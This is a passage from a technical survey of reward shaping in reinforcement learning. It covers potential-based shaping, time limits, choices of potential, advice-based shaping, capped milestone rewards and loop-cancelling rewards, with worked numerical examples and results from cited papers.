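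They object to the zero rule for tasks that give a reward only at the goal. If the potential is zero wherever an episode stops, every episode that misses the goal has the same shaped return, −Φ(s_0). In the corridor with a limit of 20 steps, an agent that stops one step from the goal and an agent that never leaves the start would both get 1. If the designer keeps the potential, the first gets 0.918 and the second gets 0.182.

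Cipollone and colleagues tested the two versions on an eight-room map, using the same potential for both. The agent that kept the potential learned noticeably faster, and early in training only its returns reflected how close it had come to the goal. The difference may also arise because their potentials are positive. Under the zero rule, an agent that runs out of time therefore loses Φ(s) on its last step, and it loses most when it is nearest the goal.

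The drawback is that the best policy for the shaped task may no longer be the best for the real one. Cipollone and colleagues deal with this by training two learners on the same experience. The first learns from task reward plus shaping and chooses the actions. The second learns from the task reward alone, and they keep its policy at the end. They prove that the second learner still converges to the best policy, provided that the first keeps trying every action and that the learning method works with actions chosen by another policy. In *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks*, Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint (2021) also gave up the strict guarantee for a weaker one, that shaping preserves the agent's long-term behaviour, and their simulated robot arms learned from less experience.

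Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues argue in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) that the second learner is often unnecessary. They prove that in a task with a goal, keeping the potential at the time limit does not change the ranking of the policies that reach the goal in time. On the same eight-room map, a single agent trained on the shaped reward did better than the pair of learners and needed half the computation.

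Their theorem doesn't compare policies that reach the goal with policies that miss it, so a large potential could still make missing the goal score higher than reaching it. If the goal and the start both have potential zero, an agent in the 300-step corridor that waits beside the goal until time runs out gains 0.049 times the potential of that cell. Waiting scores higher than walking straight in once that potential exceeds about 18.6, or about 1.12 with a 20-step limit. The potentials in the eight-room task stay below these levels because they come from a simplified task whose only reward is 1.

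For tasks in general, Canonaco and colleagues show that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if the time limit is long enough. The required length depends on the gap between the best and second-best policies. If the gap is 0.01, rewards and potentials lie between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.99, their formula gives a minimum limit of 918 steps. Designers rarely know the gap in advance, so they can seldom use the formula to set the limit.

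## Choosing the potential: distance, subgoals and learned estimates

Policy invariance doesn't depend on how good the potential is, so designers choose a potential for how quickly it lets the agent learn. At every step, a good potential gives the agent approximate information that it would otherwise learn only after many successful episodes.

### The ideal potential

According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Ng and colleagues suggested using V*, the value function of the best policy, as the potential when the designer knows it. Shaping subtracts each state's potential from its value, so with Φ = V* every state has value zero under the best policy. The Q-value of an action becomes Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one.

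In the corridor, a cell d steps from the goal has V* = 0.99^(d−1). The first step towards the goal raises the agent's potential from 0.914 to 0.923, so its shaping reward is 0.99 × 0.923 − 0.914, or zero. Bumping into the wall gives −0.009, and stepping back from the second cell gives −0.018. On the last step, the agent receives the goal reward of 1 and loses a potential of 1, so the total is again zero. Every wrong move therefore gives an immediate negative reward, while every right move gives zero. An agent whose estimates start at zero can learn the whole task by trying each action once in each cell, even if it has never reached the goal.

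Using V* as the potential requires having already solved the task. Anyone who knows V*, and the reward and next state for each action, can pick the action with the highest R + γV*(s′) without any training. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, draw the same conclusion from an older result by Eric Wiewiora. He showed that an agent with a fixed potential Φ makes the same updates as an agent that learns from the task reward alone but starts with its Q-values higher by Φ. Shaping with V* is therefore equivalent to raising the initial Q-values by V*, which only a finished training run could supply.

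Practical potentials are guesses at V*, and the agent still has to learn the difference between the guess and V*. The guess doesn't need to be close. The corridor's usual potential rises by 0.9 between the start and the last cell before the goal, while V* rises by only 0.086, but both rise toward the goal.

### Distances and the walls that defeat them

Ng and colleagues began with a guess based on distance. Their agent crossed a 10-by-10 grid from one corner to the opposite one, at a cost of 1 per step and without discounting, so V* was minus the expected number of steps to the goal. Each action moved the agent in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Random moves help about as often as they hurt, so an agent heading for the goal gets about 0.8 cells closer per step. The potential was

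Φ(s) = −(Manhattan distance to the goal)/0.8

where the Manhattan distance is the number of cells sideways plus the number up or down. The start is 18 cells from the goal and has a potential of −22.5. This potential made learning much faster, and so did one half its size, which is a poor estimate of V* everywhere except near the goal.

Now suppose the grid has a wall, and the agent stands against it with the goal 3 cells away on the other side. The only gap is 4 cells to the left, so the route around the wall takes 11 steps, with 4 to reach the gap, 3 to go through it and 4 to come back. If Φ is minus the straight-line distance divided by 10, the potential falls from −0.3 to −0.5 on the way to the gap. At γ = 0.99, the four steps to the gap give shaping rewards between −0.013 and −0.071, while pushing against the wall gives 0.003. Going around the wall is still the best policy, as the theorem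 guarantees, but an agent that has never completed the route has received only the penalties.

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, studied this trap and proposed running two attempts from the same start. If an attempt misses the goal, its score is its distance from where the other attempt ended minus its own final distance to the goal, capped at zero. In the example, two attempts that both end against the wall score −3 each. If one ends at the gap instead, it is 4 cells from the other attempt and 5 from the goal, so it scores −1. The method needs no map of the walls, but its reward is not a difference of potentials, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't cover it.

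A designer who does have a map can use the length of the shortest walkable route. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this against straight-line distance on their lava grid. In the example, the route from the wall is 11 steps long, so the first step towards the gap now earns 0.99 × (−1.0) + 1.1 = 0.11.

Finding these lengths can amount to solving the task. If actions always succeed and only the goal gives a reward, the shortest route's length d gives V* exactly, as in the corridor. A shortest-path potential is more useful when the map leaves out part of the problem, for example when a designer knows a building's floor plan but not how a robot's legs will behave there. The room maps of Cipollone and colleagues use the same idea and leave the agent to learn the details inside each room.

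### Subgoals and stages of a task

Some tasks have clear stages but no obvious distance. In another experiment by Ng and colleagues, the agent had to collect four flags in order and then go to the goal. They assumed that the five stages took about equally long. If the whole task takes about t steps and the agent has finished n stages, then it has roughly

t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5

steps to go, where the 0.5 is there because the agent is usually partway through a stage. The potential was minus this number. It needs no information about where the flags are, only how many the agent has collected.

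Okudo and Yamada set the potential to the number of subgoals reached so far, multiplied by a constant. If the subgoal is the cell halfway along the corridor and the constant is 1, the agent gains 0.99 on reaching that cell and then loses 0.01 per step, wherever it goes. The more obvious choice, a high potential at the subgoals and zero elsewhere, works badly. If the halfway cell has a potential of 1 and all others have 0, the agent gains 0.99 when it enters the cell but loses 1 when it leaves, even in the right direction.

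This potential depends on the agent's history as well as its current state. Okudo and Yamada prove that the best policy does not change, because the history up to now is the same whichever action the agent takes next. They sum the rewards over an endless episode, so in a task that ends, the count must drop to zero on the last step, like any other potential.

They asked ten people, half of them computer science graduate students, to name subgoals for two navigation tasks, and also tested a robot arm that had to pick up an object. Agents shaped with the subgoal count learned faster than agents with no shaping, with randomly chosen subgoals, or with the potential that is high at the subgoal. People can often name a few intermediate points for a task they could not perform themselves, such as steering a robot arm.

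A reward machine extends a list of subgoals to a diagram. Each node is a stage of the task, and each arrow shows which events take the agent from one stage to another. One node stands for success and another for failure that the agent cannot undo. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give each node u the potential

Φ(u) = |U| − d(u)

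where |U| is the number of nodes and d(u) is the number of arrows on the shortest path from u to success.

In one of their examples, the agent must fetch coffee and take it to an office. The diagram has four nodes: no coffee yet, coffee in hand, success and failure. Fetching the coffee should raise the potential, but it doesn't because the diagram includes an arrow straight from "no coffee yet" to success, in case the coffee machine and the office share a square. Both unfinished stages are therefore one arrow from success and have a potential of 3, so fetching the coffee earns the same shaping reward as standing still. Counting arrows ignores how long each step takes and whether it is possible on the actual map.

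The success node has a potential of 4, and the failure node has a very large negative potential because no path leads from it to success. As in any other task, the program has to set both potentials to zero when the episode ends.

In work by Parac and colleagues, agents can't always tell which stage they are in, because their sensors are sometimes wrong. In one example, the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both when there is coffee and when there isn't. But only 2 of the 108 squares have a coffee machine, so when the sensor reports coffee, the chance that the agent is at one is only 65%. The potential is the average of the stages' potentials, weighted by how likely the agent is to be in each stage. Their program also learns the diagram from these uncertain reports, and the resulting agents did about as well as agents with handmade diagrams.

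### Asking a vision-language model

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) build a potential from camera images and a short description of the goal, such as "Open a drawer". They use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text.

The agent first explores for 10,000 steps without shaping while the program saves images. From then on, the program draws 20 random pairs of saved images every 4,000 steps and asks the model which image of each pair is closer to the goal. The model can also answer that there is no difference. A small neural network then learns to give every image a score r, such that the probability of preferring image i to image j is

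exp(r_i)/(exp(r_i) + exp(r_j))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means an 88% chance. The potential is

Φ = 0.9/(1 + exp(−r))

and zero in terminal states. It can never exceed 0.9, which keeps it below the goal reward of 1, as their earlier paper recommended. A training run of a million steps needs about 5,000 comparisons. Asking for 5 comparisons at a time instead of 20 gave the worst results, while 10 or 40 made little difference.

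The tests used simulated robot arms in four tasks from Meta-World, where the arm faces a single object on a table, and three from Franka Kitchen, where many other objects are in view. The agent received a reward of 1 for every step on which the object was in its goal position. To check the labels, Müller and Kudenko took 100 images per task from expert runs and asked the model about all 10,000 ordered pairs. A model that always chose the second image would be right 49.5% of the time.

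| Task | Correct labels | Learning compared with task reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Open the microwave | 75.3% | Faster |
| Turn the burner knob | 70.2% | Faster |
| Flip the light switch | 60.4% | Faster |
| Press the button | 59.4% | Faster |
| Open the window | 54.7% | Faster |
| Open the door | 48.5% | Slightly faster |
| Open the drawer | 47.7% | Slightly faster |

Some of these labels are barely better than guesses. On the window task, the model chose the second image 94% of the time, regardless of what the images showed. On the button task, only 59.4% of the labels were correct, yet the agent learned faster than with a hand-designed reward that used the objects' exact positions. The kitchen tasks had the best labels, but learning was slower and less reliable, probably because the arm and the scene are more complex.

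Müller and Kudenko also added the network's score to the task reward directly, without taking differences. This worked about as well as potential-based shaping on the window and microwave tasks, but it interfered with learning on the button, burner and light switch tasks, where agents could settle on worse policies. This is good evidence for potential-based shaping, since both methods start from the same kind of labels.

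Müller and Kudenko also tested the door task with a program in place of the model. The program gave wrong labels at a fixed rate, and they trained 20 agents at each rate. Learning improved once at least 60% of labels were correct. With fewer than half correct, agents started out worse than those trained on the task reward alone. But even the agents whose labels were all wrong learned to open the door, and they eventually overtook the agents without shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that any shaping may make exploration more efficient. The small size of the potential must also limit the harm from wrong labels. The potential never exceeds 0.9, while an agent that keeps the door open can collect a discounted task reward of almost 100 from the moment it is open.

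### Potentials that change during training

A potential that comes from a neural network changes whenever the network learns. The shaping rewards of an episode then cancel only if the agent gives back the same potential on leaving a state that it received on entering. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, ensured this by attaching a time to each potential:

F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

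Here t is the time at which the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time at which it arrives in s′. Suppose a state has a potential of 0.5 when the agent enters it, and an update raises this to 0.8 before the agent leaves. The formula subtracts 0.5 when the agent leaves. A program that looked up the potential again would subtract 0.8, leaving an extra loss of 0.3 in the return. When the program uses the potentials from the arrival times, they all cancel as before except the one at the start, and Devlin and Kudenko proved that the best policy stays the same.

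Many learning programs complicate this by storing each step in a buffer and training on random samples from it. In Müller and Kudenko's experiments, the buffer holds 200,000 steps and the potential changes every 4,000 steps, so the potential can change 50 times while a step is stored.

If the program keeps the old shaping rewards after the potential changes, the samples become inconsistent with one another. Suppose an update raises the potential of state X from 0.5 to 0.7. The correct shaped value of X falls by 0.2, because a shaped value is the task value minus the potential. But the stored reward for a step into X was computed with the old 0.5, so the step looks 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198 worse than it is until it leaves the buffer. In the corridor, a wrong move is only 0.01 to 0.02 worse than the right one, so an error of this size could easily reverse the agent's choice.

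Müller and Kudenko avoid the mixture by rescoring the whole buffer after every update. Both terms of each shaping reward then come from the newest potential. But rescoring breaks the match between the rewards and the learner's existing estimates. If V(X) is the task value of X, the learner's estimate for X is still V(X) − 0.5, so its target for a step from s into X with task reward r is

r + 0.99 × 0.7 − Φ(s) + 0.99 × (V(X) − 0.5)

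This is 0.198 too high. The agent favours states whose potential has just risen, until it has learned their values again.

Rescoring also discards the arrival times in Devlin and Kudenko's formula, so their proof, which Müller and Kudenko cite, no longer applies directly. The original theorem for a fixed potential applies to the rescored buffer, but only until the next update, so it holds in the long run only if the potential eventually settles. Müller and Kudenko acknowledge that frequent changes may hinder convergence, and Bahrpeyma describes the relationship between the speed of these changes and the learner's stability as unresolved.

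### Advice about actions

People often find it easier to recommend an action than to rate a state. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let the potential depend on both:

F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action that the agent takes next. Shaping now lowers each Q-value by Φ(s, a), which is not the same for every action, so the order of the actions can change.

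In the corridor, a designer might give stepping forward a potential of 1 and stepping back a potential of 0. At the start of the corridor, where stepping back means bumping into the wall, shaping changes the Q-values from 0.914 for stepping forward and 0.904 for stepping back to −0.086 and 0.904. An agent that picked the action with the higher shaped Q-value would bump into the wall forever, although the advice was correct. The agent has to add the potential back when it chooses, picking the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a), where Q′ is the shaped Q-value. This correction also makes the advice work from the first step of training, because the agent follows the designer's recommendation while all the estimates are still zero.

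Even this form can lose advice. If an expert gives the same action a potential of 1 in two successive states, the difference is zero without discounting, so the agent receives no encouragement for the first of the two actions. In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues proposed a way to avoid this in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. The expert writes down any reward, R†, and the program finds a potential that reproduces it.

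To do so, the agent learns a second set of Q-values, which serve as the potential Φ, from the negative reward −R†. Once they are accurate, the Bellman equation says that Φ(s, a) equals −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) on average. Rearranging gives

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a)

so the shaping reward equals the expert's reward on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the best policy would stay the same, because shaping lowers the Q-values only by the potential at the start of learning, Φ_0. If Φ_0 is zero everywhere, the agent has nothing to add back.

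Their experiments seemed to confirm it. On a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the far corner, the expert rewarded every move to the right or down. When the agent received this reward directly, it found a loop and got worse as training went on. With the converted reward, it learned faster than an agent without advice. The method also outperformed several other kinds of shaping at balancing a pole on a cart.

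But the two claims conflict. If the shaping reward comes to equal R†, the agent trains on R + R†, and the best policy for that sum can differ from the best policy for R.

In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, located the error in the proof. The shaping rewards from time t onwards add up to −Φ_t(s, a), where Φ_t is the potential at that time. This sum equals −Φ_0(s, a) only for the first action of training. Starting the potential at zero therefore doesn't help, since it soon changes.

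The original experiments used only good advice. Behboudian and colleagues tried bad advice on a 2-by-2 grid, where the advice gave a reward of 1 for moves away from the goal. The agent with the converted reward never settled on the best policy, and more exploration didn't help. Adding Φ_t back at action selection solved that problem, but then the agent learned more slowly with good advice than with none. Good advice makes Φ increasingly negative during training, because Φ is learned from −R†. The agent therefore adds back a more negative value than those in the shaping rewards it learned from, which biases it against the recommended action.

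Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task reward only, learns Φ separately, and picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Since Φ is negative for recommended actions, subtracting it favours them. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero, after which the advice has no direct influence. PIES found the best policy despite the bad advice, and good advice sped up learning on both grids and on the pole task. On the small grid, the best C was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice, so to choose C well, a designer needs some idea of how good the advice is before training starts.

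Curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, are harder to convert because they depend on everything the agent has seen. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) introduces PBIM, which gives the bonuses as usual and subtracts their full discounted value on the last step. In a grid task with a key and a locked door, a version that also subtracts the average bonus converged after 1.26 million steps, compared with 6.07 million for the plain bonus, at the setting where the plain bonus distorted the best policy most often. However, the final subtraction has to make up for discounting, so it grows rapidly with the length of the episode. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 1,000-step episode requires subtracting about 23,000 on the last. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes,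 Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that PBIM never scored a point in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, and that a version of PIES got worse as its bonuses faded. The paper's own method, ADOPS, adjusts a bonus only when it would change whether the agent prefers an action. A variant that gradually introduced these adjustments scored higher than the plain bonus over 20 runs. However, ADOPS judges each action using the agent's own value estimates, which are least reliable early in training.

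## Progress rewards with a limited total

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but only if the designer handles discounting, episode endings and changing potentials correctly. Many designers use a cruder safeguard and limit the total progress reward an agent can receive in one episode. The best policy may then change, but the designer can calculate in advance how much task return the agent could lose as a result.

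### Rewarding each piece of progress once

An agent receives a milestone reward once per episode, when it first reaches an intermediate point. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) describes a simulated robot that must find a target in a set of hallways. The robot gets a third of the maximum reward when it has covered a third of the initial distance to the target, another third at two thirds of the distance, and the rest when it touches the target. The task was too difficult for even the largest agents when the only reward was at the target.

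A closest-distance reward gives the agent a bonus only when it gets closer to the goal than it has been earlier in the episode. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 each time the agent reaches a new closest cell in the corridor. An agent that steps forward and back until the time limit receives 0.1 only once, while the one-way bonus gave it 15. The bonuses in an episode can't total more than 1, because the agent can get only ten cells closer to the goal.

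This total can still be large compared with the task reward. *PoliFormer* (2024), which trains agents to find objects, gives 10 for success, deducts 0.01 per step and adds any reduction in the agent's closest distance to the target so far. If distance is measured in metres and the target starts 8 metres away, progress alone can earn up to 8.

Closest-distance rewards don't punish an agent for retreating, which helps when the route to the goal leads away from it. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark based on the *Sonic the Hedgehog* video games. The benchmark rewards movement to the right and penalises movement to the left. In one level, players must go left for a while, and an average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to get past the furthest point they had reached before. That is 300 to 450 steps for the agent. At γ = 0.99, a reward 300 steps away counts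 for only 5% of its value, so the later gain does little to offset the immediate penalty. Nichol and colleagues therefore trained their agents with a reward for increases in the furthest point reached, which improved performance considerably but still gave them no signal for when to turn back.

Rewarding each place only once is a weaker limit. In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018), an agent moves between street-view panoramas and reaches the goal when it is within 100 metres of it. Between 200 and 100 metres away, each panorama gives a fraction of the goal reward, which rises from 0 to 1 as the distance shrinks, but only once and only if the agent is getting closer. If the panoramas were 10 metres apart, an agent on a direct route would collect 4.5 times the goal reward before arriving. A longer route can pass more panoramas and collect slightly more, so the paper reports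 only the rewards for reaching the goal.

### How much task return the agent can lose

Suppose the shaping rewards of an episode always add up to something between 0 and B. Write J(π) for the expected undiscounted task return of policy π and S(π) for its expected shaping total. Let π* be the best policy by task return and π̂ the best by shaped return. Since π̂ has the highest shaped return,

J(π̂) + S(π̂) ≥ J(π*) + S(π*)

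Rearranging gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ S(π̂) − S(π*) ≤ B

The last step holds because S(π̂) is at most B and S(π*) is at least 0. The policy that is best under the shaped return therefore has a task return at most B below the best possible. By the same argument, shaping can't reverse the order of two policies whose task returns differ by more than B.

Suppose success is worth 1 and the milestones together are worth B = 0.2. One route succeeds 75% of the time and always passes every milestone, so its expected shaped return is 0.75 + 0.20 = 0.95. Another succeeds 90% of the time but passes no milestones, so its expected shaped return is 0.90. An agent that maximises the shaped return takes the first route and loses 0.15 of task return, which is within the limit of 0.2. If the milestones were worth less than 0.15 in total, the agent would take the second route.

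If the designer also adds penalties, the maximum loss is the difference between the highest and lowest possible shaping totals. For example, if the total can range from −0.1 to 0.2, the loss can be as large as 0.3.

The limit also holds for discounted returns if no shaping reward is negative, because discounting can then only shrink the total. But discounting also shrinks the task reward. In a corridor of 100 steps, the goal is worth only 0.370 at the start, so a loss of 0.2 would be more than half of the best possible return. A designer who wants a small relative loss has to compare B with the discounted value of success, not with the reward stated in the task description.

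### A potential that the agent never pays back

A milestone reward is closely related to the subgoal potential of Okudo and Yamada, which depends on the agent's history. Let M(h) be the total value of the milestones that the agent has reached in history h. Without discounting, the milestone reward for each step is M after the step minus M before it, so the intermediate terms cancel, as they do for any potential. Because M is zero at the start, the rewards sum to M(h_T), where h_T is the history at the end of the episode. Policy-invariant shaping would subtract this amount on the last step, but an ordinary milestone reward leaves it in the agent's return.

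An agent can't collect the same milestone reward repeatedly, because M doesn't rise when the agent reaches the same point again. But the amount left at the end depends on which milestones the agent reached, so it can favour the wrong policy. If the agent in the example had to give back its milestone reward, the totals for the two routes would go back to 0.75 and 0.90.

A closest-distance reward works the same way, with M equal to the reduction in the closest distance so far. With discounting, potential-based shaping would also include a penalty of (1 − γ)M per step, which neither of these rewards has.

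A recent navigation system shows how an agent can reach a milestone without finishing the task. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroVLN*, trained agents to follow written directions through simulated buildings. On two of their three benchmarks, the agent succeeds only if it reaches the goal region and stops there. Its reward has four weighted parts: success, first arrival at the goal region, progress, and the discovery of relevant objects up to a fixed number. Progress is the change in

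D/(D + d)

where d is the walkable distance to the goal and D is usually that distance at the start. This number rises from ½ at the start to 1 at the goal, so progress can earn at most ½ before weighting.

When Huang and colleagues removed the reward for success, the agents still visited the goal region often but completed the task less. Removing the reward for arriving there was also harmful, because success alone was too rare to learn from. Scoring each round of decisions separately could give credit to a round that reached the goal even when the agent later failed. Under that method, visits to the goal became more common during training, but the success rate declined. Scoring all rounds by the return of the whole episode worked better, but the final agent still reached the goal region in 66.7% of episodes on one benchmark and succeeded in only 52.7%.

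### The checkpoints in Google Research Football

*Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) introduced a football simulator with a milestone reward that avoids part of this problem. The basic reward is 1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. Agents rarely score early in training, so the simulator offers a second version that adds checkpoints. It divides the opponent's half into ten zones by distance to the goal and gives 0.1 the first time in each episode that the agent's team has the ball in a given zone. All ten zones together are therefore worth as much as one goal.

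When the team scores, it also receives the value of every zone it has not yet collected. Without this rule, the reward would discourage long shots. For example, in a practice scenario that ends with the first goal, a player who shoots after three zones and scores 90% of the time would average 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. A player who dribbles through all ten zones but scores only 30% of the time would average 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3, and so would seem better.

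With the rule, every episode with a goal has a return of 2. The long shot has an expected return of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 1.83, while dribbling's is still 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3. The checkpoints now make a difference only in episodes without a goal, where they reward the team for getting further.

They can still mislead. If the long shot scores 60% of the time and dribbling 40%, their returns are 1.32 and 1.40, so the agent prefers to dribble. But the possible loss is smaller than before. Suppose a policy scores with probability p and collects m on average when it fails. Its shaped return is

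p(1 + B) + (1 − p)m

where m lies between 0 and B. Comparing this return for the best shaped policy and the best scorer shows that the agent's chance of scoring is at most B(1 − p*) below the best possible, where p* is the best scorer's chance. If some policy always scores, p* is 1 and the agent loses nothing. The same holds in any task where success is worth 1 and every successful episode collects all the milestones, such as a locked room that the agent can enter only by first finding the key. In the earlier example with B = 0.2, paying the uncollected milestones on success would raise the 90% route to 1.08, above the other route's 0.95.

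Discounting weakens this fix, because the agent receives the added reward only when its team scores. At γ = 0.993, which Kurach and colleagues chose for one of their learners, a goal 500 steps away is worth 0.06 even with the rewards for all ten zones added. Entering one new zone immediately is worth 0.1.

In a full match, the team can score repeatedly, but the first goal uses up all the checkpoints, and after that only goals affect the reward. The general limit on the loss in undiscounted return is therefore one goal per match.

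Kurach and colleagues tested three learning algorithms against computer opponents of different strengths. The table shows the average goal difference, excluding checkpoint rewards, over five training runs.

| Learner and training steps | Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 50 million | Goals only | 0.09 | −0.84 | −1.39 |
| PPO, 50 million | With checkpoints | 8.71 | 1.11 | −0.75 |
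| IMPALA, 500 million | Goals only | 5.14 | −0.36 | −0.47 |
| IMPALA, 500 million | With checkpoints | 12.83 | 5.54 | 3.15 |
| Ape-X DQN, 500 million | Goals only | 8.16 | 2.01 | 0.27 |
| Ape-X DQN, 500 million | With checkpoints | 7.06 | 2.18 | 1.20 |

Checkpoints greatly helped PPO and IMPALA, which adjust the policy directly, but made little difference to Ape-X DQN, which learns Q-values. IMPALA benefited only later in training, though. After 20 million steps, it was still doing worse with checkpoints than without them at all three levels.

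### Bonuses that fade out

A designer can also reduce the progress reward to zero during training, much as PIES does with advice. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) used this method in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* to train simulated bodies that wrestle, race and take penalty kicks. At each step, the agent receives α times an exploration reward for basic skills such as standing and walking, and at the last step it also receives (1 − α) times the match result. The weight α falls steadily to zero, typically over the first 10–15% of training.

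If the exploration rewards of an episode add up to between 0 and C, the earlier argument limits the loss of task return to

αC/(1 − α)

With C = 1,000, this limit is 1,000 when α is 0.5, 111 when α is 0.1, and zero once the bonus is gone. It applies to the best policy for the reward at that moment, so an agent may still keep a bad habit it learned earlier.

Bansal and colleagues also trained agents that kept the full exploration reward throughout training. In the wrestling task, a humanoid earned 5 points for every step it stayed upright, so standing for 200 steps earned 1,000 points, the same as winning. These agents learned to stand and move towards the centre of the ring. In the penalty task, the defender learned to stand up but not to defend, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. In both tasks, the agents that kept the full reward clearly lost to agents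 whose exploration reward had faded.

A fixed schedule requires the designer to guess how long the agent will need the exploration bonus. *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman* (2024) instead ties the bonus's weight to the agent's performance in a game where players clear passages with bombs. The bonus has full weight at first and shrinks as the agent improves, until only the result of the game counts.

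### One-time and repeated bonuses written by a language model

The May 2026 study *When LLM Reward Design Fails* examined rewards designed by a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The model wrote a short program that could keep a record of earlier events in an episode, so it could give a bonus just once. The main tests used small grid worlds such as DoorKey, where the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal.

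In the one-shot condition, the model wrote the reward once. In the refined condition, it could revise the reward up to three times, after trial runs of 500 episodes each. The agents then trained for 3,000 episodes, with ten runs per condition. The table shows success rates over the last 100 episodes.

| Task | No added reward | One-shot | Refined | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
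| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The one-shot results for DoorKey had a standard deviation of 47 points, so most agents must have either nearly mastered the task or almost completely failed. When the researchers trained agents with every combination of five reward programs and five random seeds, the choice of program accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation.

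One of the worst programs gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes. Fifty steps forward earned 1 point, the most these grid worlds give for finishing the task.

Another program combined both kinds of bonus. It gave 0.2 once for picking up the key, 0.25 once for opening the door, and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key, so holding the key for 25 steps earned as much as opening the door. The agent succeeded 29% of the time in the trial run. The model then replaced the holding bonus with a reward for getting further right than before, and success rose to 67%. A second revision raised the milestone rewards to 0.5, and success reached 78%. The last version removed the exploration rewards and penalised the agent for standing still too long, and after full training the agent succeeded 99% of the time. Each revision changed several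 things at once, and the last figure comes from a longer run, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of removing the repeated bonus.

Other tests suggest that warnings about common mistakes were important. When the model received only the success rate and average reward before each revision, DoorKey agents reached 68.6% and KeyCorridor agents 11.5%. Adding a fixed list of mistakes, which began with a warning against per-step bonuses, raised these to 87.6% and 70.7%, although only the KeyCorridor difference was statistically clear.

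In a further experiment, before its first attempt, the model received a full description of the programming interface and advice to prefer one-time milestones. One-shot success was 79.2% on DoorKey and 52.1% on KeyCorridor. With this better starting prompt, later revisions no longer had a statistically clear benefit for any of the three language models tested.

The study also automatically warned of reward farming when the average shaped return was above 0.5 but success was below 20%. A capped reward can trigger this warning too. For example, an agent that collects two milestones worth 0.5 each in every episode, but hasn't yet found the goal, has a return of 1 and no successes. In a small test with three runs per condition, turning the warning off raised KeyCorridor success from 71% to 100%, probably because false alarms had led the model to change rewards that were working.

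## Progress rewards that sum to zero, around a loop and between opponents

A designer can make gains and losses in progress reward cancel instead of limiting the total. People call such rewards "zero-sum", but the term has two meanings. The reward can sum to zero around a loop, so that an agent gains nothing by returning to where it started, or between opponents, so that one side loses whatever the other gains. A reward can have either property without the other, and neither guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

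### Charging for retreat

The simplest reward that sums to zero around a loop is the plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). In the corridor, the agent gains 0.1 for a step forward and loses 0.1 for a step back. Without discounting, an episode's rewards add up to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), which is zero for any loop because the agent ends where it began.

The plain difference is potential-based shaping with γ = 1, so it suits an agent that maximises the undiscounted return. To a discounted return, it adds

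Σ γ^t [Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0) + (1 − γ) Σ γ^t Φ(s_{t+1})

with t running from 0 to T − 1. Potential-based shaping leaves only the first two terms. The third is the extra payment described earlier, 1 − γ times the potential of each state the agent enters, and it depends on the agent's route.

The table shows what happens in the corridor if the agent steps forward and back once before walking to the goal. All totals exclude the goal reward.

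| Shaping reward | Loop alone, undiscounted | Loop alone, discounted | Straight walk, discounted | Loop and then straight walk, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way bonus of 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.956 | 1.037 |
| Plain difference | 0 | 0.001 | 0.956 | 0.938 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.019 | 0.020 | 1 | 1 |

The plain difference changes the comparison between the two walks, although it gives almost no reward for the loop. Potential-based shaping rewards the loop but leaves the comparison unchanged. Khabibullaev and Dandekar give the discounted shaping reward for a loop of L steps from state s as (γ^L − 1)Φ(s), which is positive where the potential is negative and negative where it is positive.

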